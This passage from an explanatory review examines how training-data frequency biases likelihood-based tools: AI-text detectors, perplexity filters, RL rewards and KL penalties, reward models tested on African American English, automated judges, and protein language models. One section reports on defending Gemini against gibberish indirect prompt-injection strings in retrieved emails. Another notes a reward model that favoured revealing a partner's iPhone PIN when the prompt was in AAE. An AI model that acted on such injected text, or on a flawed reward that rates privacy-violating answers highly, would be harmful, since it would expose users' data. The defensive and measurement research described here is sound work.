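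| *A Tale of Two Cities*, first chapter | 2.72 | 2.75 | 0.99 | Human |
| "To Fall in Love with You" | 3.30 | 3.27 | 1.01 | Human |

Both songs are by Bob Dylan, but the second was never released. Their losses differ by 2.18 nats, most of which probably reflects how often the famous lyrics appear in the training data. Dividing the loss by the expected loss removes much of this effect, because both models assign high probability to the famous lyrics, which lowers the expected loss too, but it cannot remove all of it. If both models give the next word of a memorised text a probability of 0.9 and spread the rest evenly over ten other words, the loss is 0.11 and the expected loss is 0.56. B is then 0.19, because the most likely word is always the correct one. Training frequency does cause false positives here, but the frequency is that of one document, not of a kind of writing.

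In the four other languages Hans and colleagues examined, which included Bulgarian and Urdu, Binoculars caught few of the machine-written texts but rarely flagged human-written ones. They attribute this to the Falcon models' weakness in those languages. A model that is weak in a language assigns low probability even to ChatGPT's text, and Binoculars treats a high ratio as a sign of human authorship.

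The same should hold for dialects. In Yang's comparison, AAE raised the models' loss about twice as much as it raised their uncertainty, so B would tend to rise. Detectors would then falsely flag fewer human writers of AAE but miss more machine-written AAE. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) found such errors in a test of four open-source detectors on more than 200,000 samples covering dialect, age and five other categories. The main disparity was that the detectors missed more of the machine-written text imitating under-represented groups.

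La Cava and Tagarelli correct perplexity for word frequency without a second model. Their detector shuffles the sentences of a text (or the words, if there is only one sentence) and compares the perplexity before and after. Both versions contain the same words, so the effect of word frequency cancels in the difference between their losses. Some of the detector's other features, such as the sum of the two perplexities, are still affected by word frequency. The detector also learns what is normal separately for each domain, and it can leave a text unclassified if it resembles neither human nor machine writing. The paper reports false-positive rates up to 17 times lower than those of earlier methods.

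### High perplexity as a warning sign

Hans and colleagues also scored random sequences of tokens, which averaged a B of 1.35. Human writing averages about 1, so by this measure gibberish looks more human than human writing does. Filters that protect chatbots from gibberish attack strings flag this kind of text.

Google DeepMind tested such a filter on emails that an assistant retrieves for its user. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the filter caught 75% of the gibberish attacks against one model without flagging any harmless email. When it scored the text in 20-token windows and used the score of the most surprising window, it caught 81% with no false positives and 90.5% with a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

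Those rates apply to ordinary emails. Shi and colleagues warn that code, web addresses and mathematics may have naturally high perplexity and cause many false positives, though they did not measure how many. They also warn that there may be no single threshold or window size that suits every topic.

Scoring text in windows could make false positives more likely when the text contains a web address. Suppose a 200-token email has a loss of 3 nats per token, except for a 20-token web address with a loss of 7 nats per token. The whole email has a perplexity of 30, but a window containing only the address has a perplexity of nearly 1,100. More training data would not help much if the address contains a random identifier. Eleven characters chosen at random from the digits and the upper- and lowercase letters carry about 45 nats of information, and no model can get its average loss on them below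 that. The false positive then comes from source entropy rather than the frequency confound.

Code can have high or low perplexity, because it contains arbitrary names and numbers but also repeats itself. The perplexity filter that Ankner and colleagues applied to the Pile probably removed so much code because the code was too predictable. Whether a perplexity-based prompt filter flags a piece of code will depend on the scoring model and on what the code contains. Filters can avoid this problem by not using perplexity. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) describes one that classifies a prompt by how its representation changes across a model's layers. With each of four models, it flagged none of the harmless prompts in a programming test or a school mathematics test. Its false positives were mostly general instructions, of which it flagged between 2.9% and 6.1%.

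Even plain prose varies widely in perplexity. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) measured the perplexity of 495 ordinary passages that a search system might retrieve to answer a question, and found a mean of 29.0 and a standard deviation of 101.1. The paper argues that such natural variation makes a perplexity threshold impractical, because it would also reject legitimate passages. The standard deviation alone does not show how many legitimate passages would be rejected, since a single passage with a perplexity of about 2,300 would be enough to make it that large.

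A developer can limit false positives by setting the cut-off on harmless text. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* does this for its comparison of a text's two halves, choosing limits that at most 2.5% of harmless texts exceed. But that rate is an average over the whole sample, so if 2% of the harmless texts were computer code, the filter could reject all of them and still stay within 2.5%. A harmless document that starts as prose and ends with a table could also fail, because its two halves are very different.

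No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to report how often a high-perplexity filter rejects ordinary text in less common languages. The rate could be high or low, because rarity raises the loss per token while heavy splitting by the tokenizer lowers it. On Yang's reasoning problems, a filter that rejected anything above 1.5 times the perplexity of the standard English version would reject the typical AAE version but accept the typical Khmer translation, even though the model handles Khmer poorly.

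## Likelihood in reward models, automated judges and reinforcement learning

A reward changes what a model will write in future, whereas a filter or a detector only accepts or rejects existing text. A reward that gives familiar text higher scores can therefore make that text even more common.

Training data frequency can affect a reward directly when the reward formula contains a model's log-likelihood. Reward models and automated judges can also inherit frequency effects, because developers build them from language models and they may keep some of those models' preferences. Inherited effects are harder to establish because they don't appear in the formula.

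### The penalty for moving away from the reference model

Averaged over responses, the usual penalty for drifting from the frozen reference model is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models. For a given prompt, training therefore maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

where the sums run over all possible responses y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the best possible policy in a few lines. The probabilities must sum to 1, which adds a term λ(Σ π(y) − 1). Setting the derivative for each π(y) to zero gives

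r(y) − β ( ln [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ] + 1 ) + λ = 0

and solving for π(y) gives

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y) / β ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Taking logarithms and multiplying by β turns this into

β ln π*(y) = r(y) + β ln π_ref(y) − β ln Z

The last term is the same for every response, so responses differ only in the sum of the first two. The reference model's log-likelihood acts as a second reward with weight β.

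Suppose the reference model prefers one of two equally good phrasings 20 to 1. With β at 0.1, that preference is worth 0.1 × ln 20, or 0.30. The rarer phrasing needs a reward advantage of that size to draw level:

| Reward advantage of the rarer phrasing | Common to rare phrasing after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 |
| 0.10 | 7.4 to 1 |
| 0.30 | 1 to 1 |
| 0.50 | 1 to 7.4 |

When the rewards are equal, the penalty keeps the odds at 20 to 1 whatever the value of β. Lowering β makes small errors in the reward matter more. With β at 0.01, an accidental reward advantage of 0.03 for the common phrasing would raise the odds to 400 to 1. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows more generally that, with equal rewards or a weak penalty, the distribution that training aims for tends to be concentrated, so even perfect optimisation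 would produce little variety.

The same arithmetic gives large numbers for dialects. Suppose the AAE version of a 100-token response had a loss 0.56 nats per token higher than the SAE version, the average gap that Yang found on reasoning problems. The AAE version would then need a reward advantage of 5.6 to become equally probable. But this applies only to one exact text. If part of the gap exists because AAE offers more ways to write the same thing, each version gets only a share of the probability, and their total can still be substantial. With equal rewards, the trained model would write AAE as often as the reference model did.

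A developer could cancel the effect by subtracting β ln π_ref(y) from the reward. But then all responses with the same original reward would be equally likely, including gibberish that the reward model had overrated, which the penalty is meant to keep unlikely. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) describes a more careful version for a simple mathematical example. If p is the distribution the developer wants, the reward β ln [ p(y) / π_ref(y) ] makes the optimum exactly p by giving extra reward to responses that the reference model produces too rarely. This requires a formula for p, which nobody can write down for open-ended writing.

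*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead divides the reward by the probability the model being trained assigns to the outcome. The model produces the common phrasing 20 times as often, but the rarer one receives 20 times the reward each time, so training reinforces both equally. Adding the KL penalty to this method restores part of the reference model's preference. The division also magnifies errors, since a bad response that the reward model overrates receives the most reward when it is rare. GX-Chen and colleagues propose a different objective, meant to cover more of the high-reward answers. They report better diversity and performance for language models and for models that generate chemical structures.

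### Rewards built from the probability of a stored answer

Developers train models to reason by rewarding correct final answers. A program can check a number or run code, but it often fails to check answers written in prose. *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers* (2025) therefore replaces the checker with a method called VeriFree, which bases the reward for the model's reasoning on the probability that the model then gives to a stored correct answer.

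That probability depends on the wording of the stored answer as well as on the reasoning. Suppose that good reasoning doubles the probability of a one-token answer, once for a common word and once for a rare one:

| Stored answer | Probability before | Probability after | Gain in probability | Gain in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common word | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.69 |
| Rare word | 0.0002 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.69 |

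The reward for the same improvement is a thousand times smaller for the rare word. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* notes that VeriFree's reward produces no learning if the model starts with almost no chance of reaching the stored answer. Rewarding the log-probability removes this dependence on the starting point. It also suits long answers better, because the probability of a long sequence can shrink to almost nothing (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026).

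Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, average the probabilities of the answer's tokens instead of multiplying them, which gives a single rare word much less influence on the result. In their example, three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9, and a small change such as a synonym raises the first to 0.05. The product, adjusted for length, rises from 0.18 to 0.32, while the average rises only from 0.54 to 0.55. A seven-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 55.4 on TheoremQA, a test of applying scientific theorems, when trained with the average and 33.5 when trained with the product. On Minerva, a mathematics test, the scores were 56.5 and 34.2.

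Yu and colleagues also subtract a baseline, the average probability of the same answer when the model has done no reasoning. The reward is then the improvement due to the reasoning, limited to between 0 and 1. Leaving out the baseline lowered the two scores by 2.7 and 2.4 points. The correction by Holtzman and colleagues, which subtracts an answer's probability after a neutral prompt, has a similar aim.

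These gains may not come from removing the effect of word frequency. Many training algorithms compare several attempts at the same question. The stored answer is the same for every attempt, so a fixed baseline cancels out, except where the lower limit of 0 turns a negative reward into zero. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* also describes NOVER, which ranks attempts at the same question by the perplexity of the stored answer. This ranking also removes any constant penalty for unusual wording.

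Frequency can still affect how much each question contributes to training. RLPR drops questions whose rewards hardly vary between attempts, because they are usually too easy or too hard. A question whose stored answer is in an unfamiliar dialect or uses specialised terms might produce uniformly low probabilities and so be dropped. Yu and colleagues did not test this.

Wording can also cause checkers to misjudge answers. Yu and colleagues had people judge eight responses to each of 100 questions, 50 from a mathematics collection and 50 from a general one. On the general questions, a rule-based checker had only a 61% chance of ranking a correct response above an incorrect one, mainly because it failed to recognise correct answers that were phrased differently. A trained checker reached 69%, and the probability reward did better than both, even when computed with a model of only half a billion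 parameters.

### Human raters and typical text

Reward models learn from people's choices between pairs of responses. If raters prefer familiar wording, a reward model that predicts their choices perfectly will prefer it as well. Psychologists have long found that people come to like things they meet often and readily trust text that is easy to read. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call the resulting preference **typicality bias** and represent it, leaving aside a noise term, as

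r(x, y) = r_true(x, y) + α ln π_ref(y | x)

To estimate α, they used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored responses separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with the same correctness score, and found that the response with the higher likelihood per token tended to be rated more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 with likelihoods from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 with those from GLM 4.5, each with an uncertainty of 0.07.

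Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) exp( r_true(y) / β )

With α and β both at 0.1, the exponent is 2. If one of two equally good phrasings starts out 20 times as likely as the other, it ends up 400 times as likely, and the rarer one would now need a real advantage of 0.60 to become equally likely. The KL penalty alone preserves the reference model's preference, but typicality bias strengthens it.

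The estimate of 0.57 needs converting before it can be used in this formula, because it is based on log-likelihood per token and the formula uses the total. For a response of 100 tokens, it becomes 0.0057 per nat of total log-likelihood. With β at 0.1, the exponent would then be about 1.06, a slight sharpening, and it would be larger for shorter responses or a smaller β. The measured bias therefore seems too weak to explain a large loss of variety in long texts by itself.

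Some of this effect may not be bias, because pairs matched on correctness can still differ in clarity, tone and completeness. Clear writing, for example, may be both more predictable and more helpful.

Other stages of training also reduce variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes research that found most of the loss of variety occurs when models learn from preferences. It also reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one model's habit of writing about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data. This is also an effect of frequency, but it comes from a small dataset used late in training, so the base model's likelihood would not show it. Fine-tuning does not always make output more uniform, however. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates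 example responses, can leave it either less or more varied than the target text, depending on the model and dataset.

The remedy in *Verbalized Sampling* requires no training. Users ask the model for several responses and their probabilities instead of one response. In creative writing, this made the output 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse. But the method restores the base model's frequencies instead of removing their influence. When Zhang, Yu and colleagues used it to ask Claude 4 Sonnet to name a US state, the stated probabilities closely followed how often each state appeared in RedPajama, a public training corpus. States that rarely appear in the corpus would therefore still be uncommon answers.

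### Word frequency in reward models

The most direct test of whether reward models favour common words comes from Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. They used ten high-ranking public reward models, built on Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama, to score every token in the model's vocabulary as a response to the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3 and 256,000 for Gemma. They repeated the test with "best" and "worst" in place of "greatest".

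For each model and prompt, they tested by regression whether words that are more frequent in English got higher scores. Positive words are more common than negative ones and also make better answers to two of the questions, so the researchers repeated the test while controlling for each word's sentiment. These are the numbers of models with a significant positive association:

| Prompt | Frequency alone | Controlling for sentiment |
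|---|---|---|
| Best thing ever | 10 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Greatest thing ever | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Worst thing ever | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

For "best", sentiment seems to explain most of the association. For "worst", sentiment works against any preference for frequent words, because positive words are common but make bad answers, so it makes sense that controlling for sentiment strengthened the result. "Best" and "greatest" mean nearly the same thing, so the difference between 2 and 5 models suggests that the effect is weak enough for small changes to move it across the significance threshold. These counts do not measure the size of the effect.

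Frequency does not dominate these scores. One Gemma model gave "sonder", a word coined in 2012, one of its highest scores. By contrast, fine-tuned language models assigned the highest probabilities to common openings such as "The" and "A". The test may understate the effect of frequency, because only fairly common words have their own token.

Christian and colleagues (2025) suspect that the preference for common words comes from the base model, since developers make a reward model by adapting a trained language model to output a score. They did not test this explanation. Raters who like familiar words would produce the same pattern, and common words may be better answers for reasons that sentiment does not capture.

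### Preferences inherited from pretraining

A follow-up study, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), tested whether a reward model keeps preferences from its base model. It compared words about individual achievement, such as "success" and "freedom", with words about relationships, such as "love" and "friends". In answers to positive prompts, reward models built on Llama ranked achievement words higher than those built on Gemma, which ranked relationship words higher. The log-probabilities of the underlying language models differed in the same way, even before instruction tuning.

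The researchers then trained their own reward models from small Llama and Gemma models, using the same preference data and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start, narrowed over roughly the first third of training, and then stopped narrowing. Larger datasets made it smaller, and about 100,000 preference pairs removed most of it. But reward models built on Qwen still differed from the other two after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models also kept a large gap after training on more than 630,000 pairs, possibly because the group's training method deliberately preserves part of the base model.

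This is good evidence that a language model's log-probabilities can carry over into rewards, which makes the leakage explanation for word frequency plausible. The study does not confirm that explanation, because it compared two kinds of values rather than common and rare words, and it did not measure how often the words appeared in either model's training data.

If leakage occurs, a developer who uses the same base model for the reward model and the reference model counts the base model's bias toward common phrasings twice. Suppose the reward model adds an undeserved 0.1 to the score of a common phrasing because the base model gave it a high probability. With β at 0.1 and reference odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the common phrasing, the rarer one then needs a real advantage of 0.40 instead of 0.30 to become equally likely. Reducing the KL penalty would not remove the 0.1 that comes from the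 reward model.

### Dialects in reward models

Rewards could also follow the gap in loss between dialects. In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with a better and a worse response. They then converted the prompts and responses into AAE using rules for grammar and spelling. All 17 models chose the better response less often in AAE, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. One model favoured a refusal when a prompt in SAE asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, but favoured a response that revealed a PIN when the prompt was in AAE. The researchers suggest that a shortage of AAE in the preference data may partly explain the errors.

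The models' overall preference between the dialects depended on the texts. On the rule-converted responses, all 17 models scored SAE higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. On 2,365 pairs written by people, six models significantly preferred SAE, nine preferred AAE and two showed no clear preference. The converted texts may have scored lower because they sounded artificial. AAE speakers had rated the naturalness of text produced by the spelling rules at only 3 out of 5. The human-written pairs were also an imperfect test because most were tweets and the reward models had to score them without a prompt.

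The human-written pairs are the best evidence that rewards don't simply follow likelihood. Most come from the same collection of tweets in which Yang found that the AAE version typically had almost three times the perplexity of the SAE version. If likelihood determined the reward, nearly all the models should have preferred SAE.

Some of the 17 models use **direct preference optimisation** (DPO), which trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The reward for a response is then the ratio of its likelihood under the trained model to its likelihood under the original model, so the effect of a dialect being unfamiliar to the original model should largely cancel out. On the human-written pairs, the three models with "DPO" in their names all preferred AAE, by 0.14, 0.44 and 0.49 standard deviations. This fits the expected cancellation, but three models is a small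 sample, and all three still preferred SAE on the rule-converted texts.

Mire and colleagues also gave the models prompts in AAE and compared their scores for the same response in AAE and in SAE. All 17 favoured the SAE version. This matters more for training than a low average score for AAE does, because reinforcement learning often compares responses to the same prompt. Training with these models would teach a chatbot to answer AAE speakers in SAE. Whether that is a fault depends partly on what those users want, and Mire and colleagues cite a study in which AAE speakers rated an AAE chatbot as less desirable than an SAE one.

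Yang tested ten reward models on reasoning problems, keeping the answer the same and changing only the dialect of the question. A positive number here means a higher average reward when the question was in SAE:

| Task | Difference in reward, SAE minus AAE |
|---|---|
| Algorithms | +0.43 |
| Mathematics | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Logic | −0.08 |
| Planning | −0.14 |

Each model's preferred dialect depended on the task, and the differences were small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation. The AAE questions had higher loss, so a reward that followed likelihood should have favoured SAE on every task. The differences would have little effect on training that compares only answers to the same question, since all the answers share the question's dialect.

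Yang also scored individual tokens as answers to the "greatest thing ever" question. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored an average of 0.55 higher than tokens found only in the SAE texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". A penalty for unfamiliar dialect words would produce the opposite result. This is weak evidence of a preference for dialect, though, because the two sets of tokens also differ in meaning, and "Calculate" is a strange answer to that question in any variety of English. Positive and negative words likewise differ in more than frequency.

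### Automated judges

Developers often ask a language model to grade text directly, for example on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt tells this judge what to look for, and likelihood appears nowhere in the instructions. Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, proposed a way to check whether it influences the grade anyway. For each text t, they calculate

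- the log-likelihood of the text, given the task and the input
- the judge's grade minus the average human grade, after putting both on the same scale

A judge's **likelihood bias** is the rank correlation, across a dataset, between its scoring errors and the likelihood of the texts it scores. A value of 0 means that the errors are unrelated to likelihood, and a positive value means that the judge tends to overrate likely texts.

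They tested GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 13B, both now old, on two tasks: turning structured data into sentences and correcting grammar. GPT-3.5 does not reveal the likelihood of a given text, so they used Llama 2's figures for both judges. To reduce the bias, they looked for training examples where likelihood and the error in the grade were both very high or both very low. They put eight of these in the prompt with the correct human grades. The comparison condition had eight random examples, so only the choice of examples differed:

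| Task | Judge | Bias, random examples | Bias, chosen examples | Agreement with people, random | Agreement with people, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data to text | GPT-3.5 | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.58 |
| Data to text | Llama 2 13B | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Grammar correction | GPT-3.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| Grammar correction | Llama 2 13B | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Agreement is the rank correlation between the judge's grades and human grades. Every figure improved, but of these overall results only the rise in GPT-3.5's agreement on the first task was clearly significant. The correction requires human grades for a set of examples and makes prompts longer than they would be without examples.

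On the data-to-text task, GPT-3.5's bias was 0.43 for relevance and 0.40 for whether the text covered all the data, but only 0.26 for fluency. Ohi and colleagues expected such a difference, since likelihood is a reasonable guide to fluency but not to whether a sentence left out a fact. They also suggest that likelihood bias may help explain why judges tend to favour their own output, which has a high likelihood under the same model.

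Part of the measured bias may come from length. The formula uses the total log-likelihood, which is higher for shorter texts. A sentence that omits some of the data is usually shorter, so if the judge overlooks the omission, the formula shows a bias towards likely text even if likelihood did not affect the grade. Using the loss per token would remove most of this problem. Separating word frequency from other causes of high likelihood would require another test, such as comparing grades for two texts that differ only in how common their words are.

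## Protein models and the species they were trained on

A basic weakness of dialect studies is that researchers rarely know how much text in each dialect a model was trained on. Protein databases record the species each sequence comes from, so biologists can count the sequences from each species. They also have a practical interest in what a likelihood score measures, because they use such scores to decide which proteins to make.

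A protein is a chain of amino acids, of which there are 20 standard kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Protein language models learn from millions of these strings. Many of them, including the widely used ESM family, are **masked** models: during training, the developers hide some of the amino acids and the model predicts them from the ones on both sides. To score a protein of L amino acids, researchers hide each one in turn and average the log-probabilities of the correct answers:

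pseudo-log-likelihood = (1/L) Σ ln p(xᵢ | all the other amino acids)

This converts to a loss, in nats per amino acid, and to a perplexity in the same way as for text. A model that assigned equal probability to each of the 20 amino acids would have a loss of 3.0 and a perplexity of 20.

Evolution tends to eliminate mutations that break a protein, so most sequences in a database belong to proteins that work. Biologists therefore read a high likelihood as a sign of **fitness**, which includes activity, stability and binding. This works moderately well. Gordon, Lu and Abbeel (2025), in *Protein Language Model Fitness Is a Matter of Preference*, used ESM-2, a model with 650 million parameters, to predict the results of 217 experiments that measured the effects of mutations. The average rank correlation was 0.44.

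But the databases also reflect which organisms biologists chose to study. Arcadia Science (2024), a biology research company, points out that the databases grew without any plan for sampling the diversity of life.

### The same protein in different species

*Protein language models are biased by unequal sequence sampling* (Ding and Steinhardt, 2024) compares the likelihoods that models assign to versions of the same protein from different species. It converts these likelihoods into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The version with the higher likelihood wins each comparison, and a species whose versions win consistently gets a high rating. Some species had systematically higher likelihoods regardless of the protein. According to a summary by Valence Labs, a drug-discovery research group, species identity explained between 26% and 69% of the variance in likelihood, depending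 on the model, after controlling for protein type.

Ding and Steinhardt accounted for what a model learns from related species by adding those species' sequence counts to each species' own, weighted by the time since their last common ancestor. If mutations accumulate at a fixed rate, that time determines how much of their sequences two species should still share. For example, if a species has 100 sequences of its own and a close relative has 10,000 with an expected overlap of 80%, its effective count is 8,100. A reader commented on the paper's Sciety page that this weighting substantially increased the fraction of the bias that the counts explained, even though real mutation rates vary. The correction resembles the effective share that Cao and colleagues calculated for languages, but the weights come from evolutionary history instead of another training run.

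Ding and Steinhardt conclude that unequal representation in the databases causes much of the bias. Dialect studies cannot yet support such a conclusion, because Yang had matched texts but no counts, and Deas and colleagues relied on an unreliable classifier for their counts. With proteins, researchers can check across many species whether scores rise with the amount of related training data.

This is still a correlation, because nobody assigned the counts at random. Biologists have sequenced some branches of life far more than others, and proteins from those branches may also be easier to predict for reasons unrelated to the database. As with dialects, separating source entropy from excess loss would require retraining, in this case on a rebalanced database.

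The bias matters most in protein design, where biologists change amino acids to raise the likelihood. Suppose a species from hot springs has an unusual amino acid that helps one of its proteins withstand heat. If a model trained mostly on other species gives that amino acid a probability of 0.1 and the common alternative at the same position 0.6, switching to the common one raises the log-likelihood by ln 6, or 1.8 nats, and removes the adaptation. Ding and Steinhardt found that the bias can harm attempts to make proteins more stable at high temperatures. Gordon and colleagues write that the designs in that study often reverted to over-represented relatives of the starting protein.

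### Viral proteins

Viruses are an extreme case of under-representation. Bigot, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *Viral Proteins Reveal Geometry of Protein Language Models*, counted the entries in UniRef50, the database behind the ESM models, which groups similar sequences into clusters. It has 46.3 million clusters of proteins from cellular organisms and 390,300 from viruses, a ratio of 119 to 1. These are the median perplexities under ESMC-600M, a newer ESM model, with the equivalent losses:

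| Proteins | Median perplexity | Loss (nats per amino acid) |
|---|---|---|
| Cellular, released before the model | 3.2 | 1.16 |
| Cellular, released after the model | 5.3 | 1.67 |
| Viral | 15.3 | 2.73 |

The typical viral protein has a loss only 0.27 nats below uniform guessing. This is 1.57 nats higher than the loss for older cellular proteins, while newly released cellular proteins exceed the older ones by about a third of that gap. Bigot and colleagues infer that exposure to the training data does not explain the whole gap. Their comparison rules out memorisation of individual proteins as the full explanation, but not training share, because a new cellular protein may still have many relatives in the database.

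The researchers think viral proteins score badly both because they are scarce in the training data and because they evolve under different constraints, such as high mutation rates and compact genomes. In early results, fine-tuning on viral sequences lowered the perplexity of viral proteins, so at least part of their high perplexity comes from what the models had not learned.

Perplexity also dominates these models' internal representations of proteins. Bigot and colleagues averaged the representations of each protein's amino acids and looked for the direction in which the averages varied most. In ESMC-600M, this direction accounted for 73.1% of the variance, and proteins' positions along it had a rank correlation of 0.96 with perplexity. Cellular proteins lay at one end and random or shuffled sequences at the other, with viral proteins in between. The same pattern appeared in ESM3-open, whose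 training data contained no viruses.

Larger models improved predictions much more for some viruses than for others. The proportion of human viral proteins with a perplexity below 5 rose from about 5% with 300 million parameters to about 17% with 6 billion. Papillomaviruses and retroviruses gained roughly 60%, but most proteins from the influenza and herpesvirus families stayed above 5. Bigot and colleagues suggest that larger models help more when a viral protein has relatives among cellular proteins. Retroviruses, for instance, copy their genes with an enzyme that also occurs in mobile stretches of DNA in plants and animals. If they are right, a larger model makes better use of related training data but does little for proteins that have none.

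Bigot and colleagues also tested whether perplexity could identify human viral proteins, which might help to screen sequences for biosecurity risks. They compared it with a simple classifier trained on the models' internal representations, setting both to flag 1% of cellular proteins:

| Model | Viral proteins caught by perplexity | Caught by the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| ESM2, 15 billion parameters | 26.9% | 88.3% |
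| ESMC, 6 billion | 39.2% | 96.7% |
| ESM3, 98 billion | 36.1% | 90.6% |

Perplexity became a worse signal in the largest ESM2 and ESM3 models, probably because some viral proteins had become easier to predict. The classifier learned from labelled examples, which perplexity does not need, and it detects viral origin rather than danger. The researchers did not test a working screening system.

### Repeats within a sequence

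A protein can also get an excellent score without resembling anything in the database. Kantroo, Wagner and Machta (2025), in *In-Context Learning can distort the relationship between sequence likelihoods and biological fitness*, found that many of the natural protein segments with the lowest perplexities under ESM2 consisted of repeated motifs. When they joined each of 1,000 segments to a copy of itself, perplexity fell to about 1, the lowest possible value. Duplicating random strings of amino acids, which started with much higher perplexities, also lowered their perplexity to about 1.

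The model predicted hidden amino acids by copying them from the matching position in the other copy. When the researchers hid an amino acid in one copy, the model predicted it with near certainty, but it became uncertain again when they also hid the matching amino acid. When they instead replaced the matching amino acid with one that did not fit chemically, the model predicted the replacement. Copying still lowered perplexity when the two copies differed at half of their positions.

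The masked score causes part of the problem because it lets the model use each copy to predict the other. A left-to-right model must predict the first copy without access to the second, so its loss on a doubled random string should average at least half of 3.0 nats, a perplexity of about 4.5. Kantroo and colleagues found a smaller drop in ProGen2, a left-to-right model. The effect also depended on architecture. One masked model without ESM2's transformer design copied reliably only when the repeated unit was shorter than about 70 amino acids, and another's predictions never reached full certainty.

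Training share cannot explain any of this, because those random strings were not in the models' training data. A design program that maximised the score could raise it by adding repeats.

### Comparing a mutant with the original

To predict the effect of a mutation, biologists usually compare the mutant with the unmutated protein, which they call the **wild type**. For a masked model, the score is

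score = Σ [ ln p(mutant amino acid) − ln p(original amino acid) ]

where the sum runs over the changed positions and the model predicts each one from the rest of the original protein. A negative score means that the model considers the mutation harmful.

The comparison cancels whatever contributes equally to both sequences, including the loss at unchanged positions and any fixed penalty for belonging to a rare species. A virus protein with a loss of 2.7 nats therefore does not look defective just because the model predicts viruses badly.

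The subtraction leaves a bias toward particular amino acids. Ren and colleagues subtracted a second model's likelihood to detect unfamiliar bacteria, but here both terms come from the same model, so its bias toward common species cancels only where the two sequences agree. In the hot-spring example, the score favors losing the adaptation, at +1.8. With whole-sequence likelihoods, the subtraction also doesn't help a designer choose between mutants of one protein, because it takes the same number off every candidate and leaves their order unchanged.

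The size of the score also still depends on how confidently the model predicts the original. The probabilities of the 20 amino acids must add up to 1, so a higher probability for the original leaves less for the others. The table assumes that the remainder is spread evenly over the 19 alternatives:

| Probability of the original | Probability of each alternative | Score of any mutation |
|---|---|---|
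| 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.037 | −2.1 |
| 0.90 | 0.0053 | −5.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.00053 | −7.5 |

A model scores every mutation in a protein as harmless if it has learned too little about that protein, and as disastrous if it is overconfident. A single cut-off for "harmful" would therefore flag more mutations in proteins that are well represented in the training data than in rarer ones, even if the real effects were the same.

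### Very low and very high starting scores

Experiments show both failures. Gordon and colleagues found that ESM-2 predicted the effects of mutations badly when the original protein had a very low likelihood. Predictions improved as the likelihood rose, then got worse again near the highest likelihoods, especially in large models. Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Language Model Scaling on Protein Fitness Prediction*, found the same rise and fall across 154 experiments and many kinds of model. Predictions were best at a loss of about 1.2 nats per amino acid. In the virus study, the typical cellular protein has a loss close to that value, while the typical viral protein has a loss far above it.

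In a cell growth experiment on PTEN, a protein that suppresses tumours, scores from the ESM2 model with 150 million parameters had a correlation of 0.55 with the measured effects of mutations. The correlations for the models with 8 million and 15 billion parameters were below 0.3, because the small model rated most mutations as nearly neutral and the large one rated most as very harmful.

Scarcity of related training data is a good explanation for poor predictions at low likelihoods. Gordon and colleagues fine-tuned ESM-2 separately for each experiment on the 1,000 database proteins most similar to the original protein. This improved predictions for proteins with a low initial likelihood and worsened them for proteins with a high one. Fine-tuning only when the initial loss was above 1.4 nats raised the average correlation from 0.439 to 0.462, whereas fine-tuning every time lowered it to 0.398.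 Because the researchers added the data themselves, this is stronger evidence than a correlation with database counts.

The drop in performance at high likelihoods is harder to explain by frequency. Hou and colleagues found that proteins with more relatives in the training data tended to have higher likelihoods, but that an excess of relatives did not cause the drop. Likelihoods also vary by chance. Across five models that differed only in their random seed, losses varied by more than 0.5 nats for about 10% of proteins, and one protein had a loss of 1.1 under one model and 2.3 under another. A gap measured on a few proteins with a single model could therefore be partly due to chance.

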